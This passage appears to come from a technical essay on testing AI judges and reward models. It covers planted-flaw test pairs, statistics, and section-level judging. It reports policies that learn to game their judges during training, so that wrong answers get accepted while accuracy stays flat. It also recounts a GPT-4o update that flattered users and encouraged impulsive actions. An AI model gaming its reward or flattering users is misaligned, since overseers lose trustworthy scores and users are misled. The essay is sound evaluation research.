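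These figures assume that there are no ties and that all pairs are independent. If 40% of pairs tie, the developer needs about 323 to end up with 194 decided ones. Ten pairs made from the same report are also partly redundant, because a scorer that copes well with one tends to cope with the others. For m pairs per report with a correlation of c between their results, the required number grows by a factor of

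1 + (m − 1) × c

With ten pairs per report and a correlation of 0.1, the required number of pairs rises by a factor of 1.9, from 194 to about 370. Adding more reports therefore helps more than adding edits to the same ones.

All 18 cells together need about 3,500 pairs, even without these corrections. If the developer tests each cell separately at the 5% level, a scorer that detects nothing has a 60% chance of producing at least one falsely significant result. The simplest remedy is to choose the most important cell in advance and treat unexpected results in the others as tentative until they are checked on new texts.

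### Are planted flaws too easy?

*Beyond Imitation* (2026), a study of AI peer review, tested several systems on contradictions that a language model had planted in papers. All the systems did worse on real mistakes.

*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) evaluates a system that answers questions from databases and withholds doubtful answers. Checks by an AI judge led the system to withhold 70% to 90% of answers with planted errors, depending on the type of error, but it withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had actually produced. It also withheld a third to two-fifths of the unaltered correct answers, so its confidence score distinguished real errors from correct answers much less well than the results on planted errors suggested.

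The difficulty also depends on which model writes the flaws. When Li, Liu and colleagues used Claude instead of GPT-4o, the pairs became up to 40 points harder, even though both sets were rated equally subtle. The ranking of the judges changed much less. A planted-flaw test is therefore better at comparing scorers than at predicting how many natural errors a scorer will miss. To predict that, the developer needs errors from real outputs, such as those that editors corrected in earlier reports, with the corrected version as the sound copy. There will be fewer of these, and their results should be reported alongside those for planted flaws, not averaged with them.

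### Judging section by section

Giving the judge one section at a time should make a single error easier to notice. Wang, He and colleagues compared judgments of whole reports and short passages. With a rubric, GPT-5.4's detection rate rose from 38.0% on whole reports to 55.3% on short passages, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 32.5% to 56.9%. Without a rubric, GPT-5.4's rate rose by only 2.8 points.

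The gains probably overstate what a developer would see in practice, because the researchers gave the judge the altered passage directly. A judge that checks a whole report also reads the sound passages, and it may wrongly flag any of them. With 20 sections and a 5% false-alarm rate per section, it would flag 64% of sound reports.

Judging the whole text worked better than judging each section for flaws that depend on context, such as drifting from the question. This is a reason to combine the two methods, with a judge for each section and a final check for conflicts between sections. *Dr-CiK* (2026) builds test material in a similar way, with separate judges to verify each stage and a final judge to look for inconsistencies across all the documents.

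The evidence supports section-by-section judging for local errors, but it doesn't show how much the final check adds. A developer can measure this with the planted pairs by running the judge on whole reports, on sections alone, and on sections with a final check. The comparison is fair only if the three setups have similar false-alarm rates, since a judge can catch more flaws just by flagging more text.

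### Do test scores predict training results?

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. They trained the same policy against each judge. The reward rose in both runs, but the policy trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the results of the one trained against RRM-32B collapsed.

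On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on unsound reasons, such as preferring a consoling reply because it used bullet points, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Across the judges that Lai and colleagues studied, a score that counted correct verdicts only when their reasons were sound predicted training results better than accuracy did. A planted-flaw test can apply the same standard by having the judge explain its choice and checking whether the explanation names the flaw.

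Other results depend on the benchmark:

- *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models on prompts in several languages. Scores on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while scores on the study's own benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60%.
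- In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best of three benchmarks had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with results after reinforcement learning and 0.26 with best-of-n results.
- In one group of eight strong reward models in *RewardBench 2* (2025), benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, but the trained policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best policy.

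A benchmark seems to predict training results better when its texts resemble those the policy will write. This is a reason to test a scorer on long reports if it will be used to score them. Even then, a higher detection rate doesn't guarantee a better policy, and only a training run can show whether it produces one.

### Testing on a trained policy's outputs

A scorer's miss rate can change during training because the policy learns which errors the scorer misses. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on school mathematics against judges that weren't given the correct answers. A 3-billion-parameter judge accepted 27% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at the start and 86% after 100 to 150 steps. For a 7-billion-parameter judge, the figure rose from 16% to 47%. The policy's accuracy on new problems didn't improve in either case. Testing the judges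 on text written before training would have greatly understated their later miss rates.

The developer should save the policy at several points during a trial training run and have each version answer the same held-out prompts. The training judge scores the outputs, and so does a second judge that doesn't use the training rubric, so it can mark down faults the rubric leaves out. Yang, Guo and colleagues ran their checks every 20 steps and tracked the gap between the two judges' scores. They point out that a fixed bias in either judge can't make the gap grow.

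But if both judges share a weakness, the gap between their scores may stay small while the policy exploits it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against judges that reason before scoring also earned higher and higher scores from a separate reference judge. Their scores rose suddenly after 700 to 1,000 steps, probably because they had discovered effective ways to earn high rewards. The scores alone can't show whether the texts had improved or a trick worked on both judges, so someone has to read the texts.

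The developer can also use the same outputs to find habits that aren't visible in any single text, by counting recurring words, openings and sentence patterns across prompts, before and after training. A sample needs 299 outputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one example of a habit that occurs in 1% of outputs. Measuring how fast the habit is growing takes many more.

### Labels that share the judge's gaps

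When an AI judge supplies the labels, a test can measure agreement with that judge instead of accuracy. In the study by Lai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. It also had the lowest rate of unsound reasons, between 1.6% and 5.6%, but because of its role in the grading, that rate is weak evidence that its reasons were sound.

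Using judges from several model families reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Selvam and Ghosh had three models judge the same answers and found that models were about as good at catching planted errors in their own answers as in others'. In *Dr-CiK*, judges from different laboratories ranked research systems identically. But judges can agree and all be wrong. In *EngTrace*, leaving out the judge from a model's own family barely changed that model's score. Yet each judge on the panel accepted at least 90% of the incorrect steps it checked from all but one of the models.

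Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate the risk that a panel is wrong about a particular item, without knowing the right answer. They use three warning signs. U is high when the panel's combined preference is close to even, C when a judge's confidence doesn't fit what the other judges' verdicts would predict, and S when verdicts shift after a harmless change, such as swapping the order of the answers. Each is a percentile between 0 and 1, and

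risk = 1 − ((1 − U) × (1 − C) × (1 − S))^(1/3)

For an item with values of 0.84, 0.78 and 0.75, the risk is 0.79. On human comparisons of chatbot answers, the panel's majority was wrong in 34% of all cases but in 19.5% of the half with the lowest risk. In the half where the judges' average probability was most decisive, the majority was wrong in 22.9% of cases, so the more elaborate risk score helped moderately. The risk score was also 0.97 for one item on which every judge had agreed on the wrong answer, because the verdicts shifted under the altered conditions.

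The developer can have people review the riskiest verdicts first. Ba and colleagues warn that a low-risk verdict can still be wrong if the judges share a bias. If every judge confidently overlooks the same missing caveat, all three signs of risk may be absent, so people should also review a random sample of the low-risk items.

### Human readers

People miss flaws too, so the evaluation should also measure how well human reviewers detect them. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives readers written reasoning with one planted, manually verified error and tests whether they notice and can locate it. Adding a few flawed copies to the reports that experts review makes it possible to measure each expert's detection rate and compare it with the scorer's.

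Experts also disagree. If two experts are each right 85% of the time on a choice between two texts, and their errors are independent, they agree in 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of cases. A judge that agrees with one of them 75% of the time may therefore be as good as the other expert. The developer should report how often the experts agree and separate out the cases where they still differ after discussion. Planting flaws avoids part of this problem because the edit supplies the label, although experts can still dispute whether an omitted caveat mattered. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of factual errors in medical answers, relies on adjudication, a further review of the individual judgments. It added GPT-5's verdicts on single sections to the judgments under review.

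Tests and expert readers gave conflicting assessments of an April 2025 update to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version of GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Its training included an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

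OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good before the update launched, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required for a launch measured it. The company went ahead because of the users' reactions, finished releasing the update on April 25, and began withdrawing it three days later.

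The users' reactions were weak evidence that the model wasn't sycophantic, since people may enjoy flattery and training had rewarded the model for their approval. The testers' doubts were better evidence but hard to act on. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so this case doesn't tell us how much weight such doubts deserve in general. The company has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals, even when the quantitative results are good.

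A developer who suspects that the scorer is missing a flaw can test for it. Testers collect the answers that felt wrong, look for a feature those answers share, and write pairs of answers that differ only in that feature. If the scorer rates the worse version higher, the developer has found the flaw before users do. If it doesn't, the testers may have been reacting to something else, which they can look for in the answers they collected.
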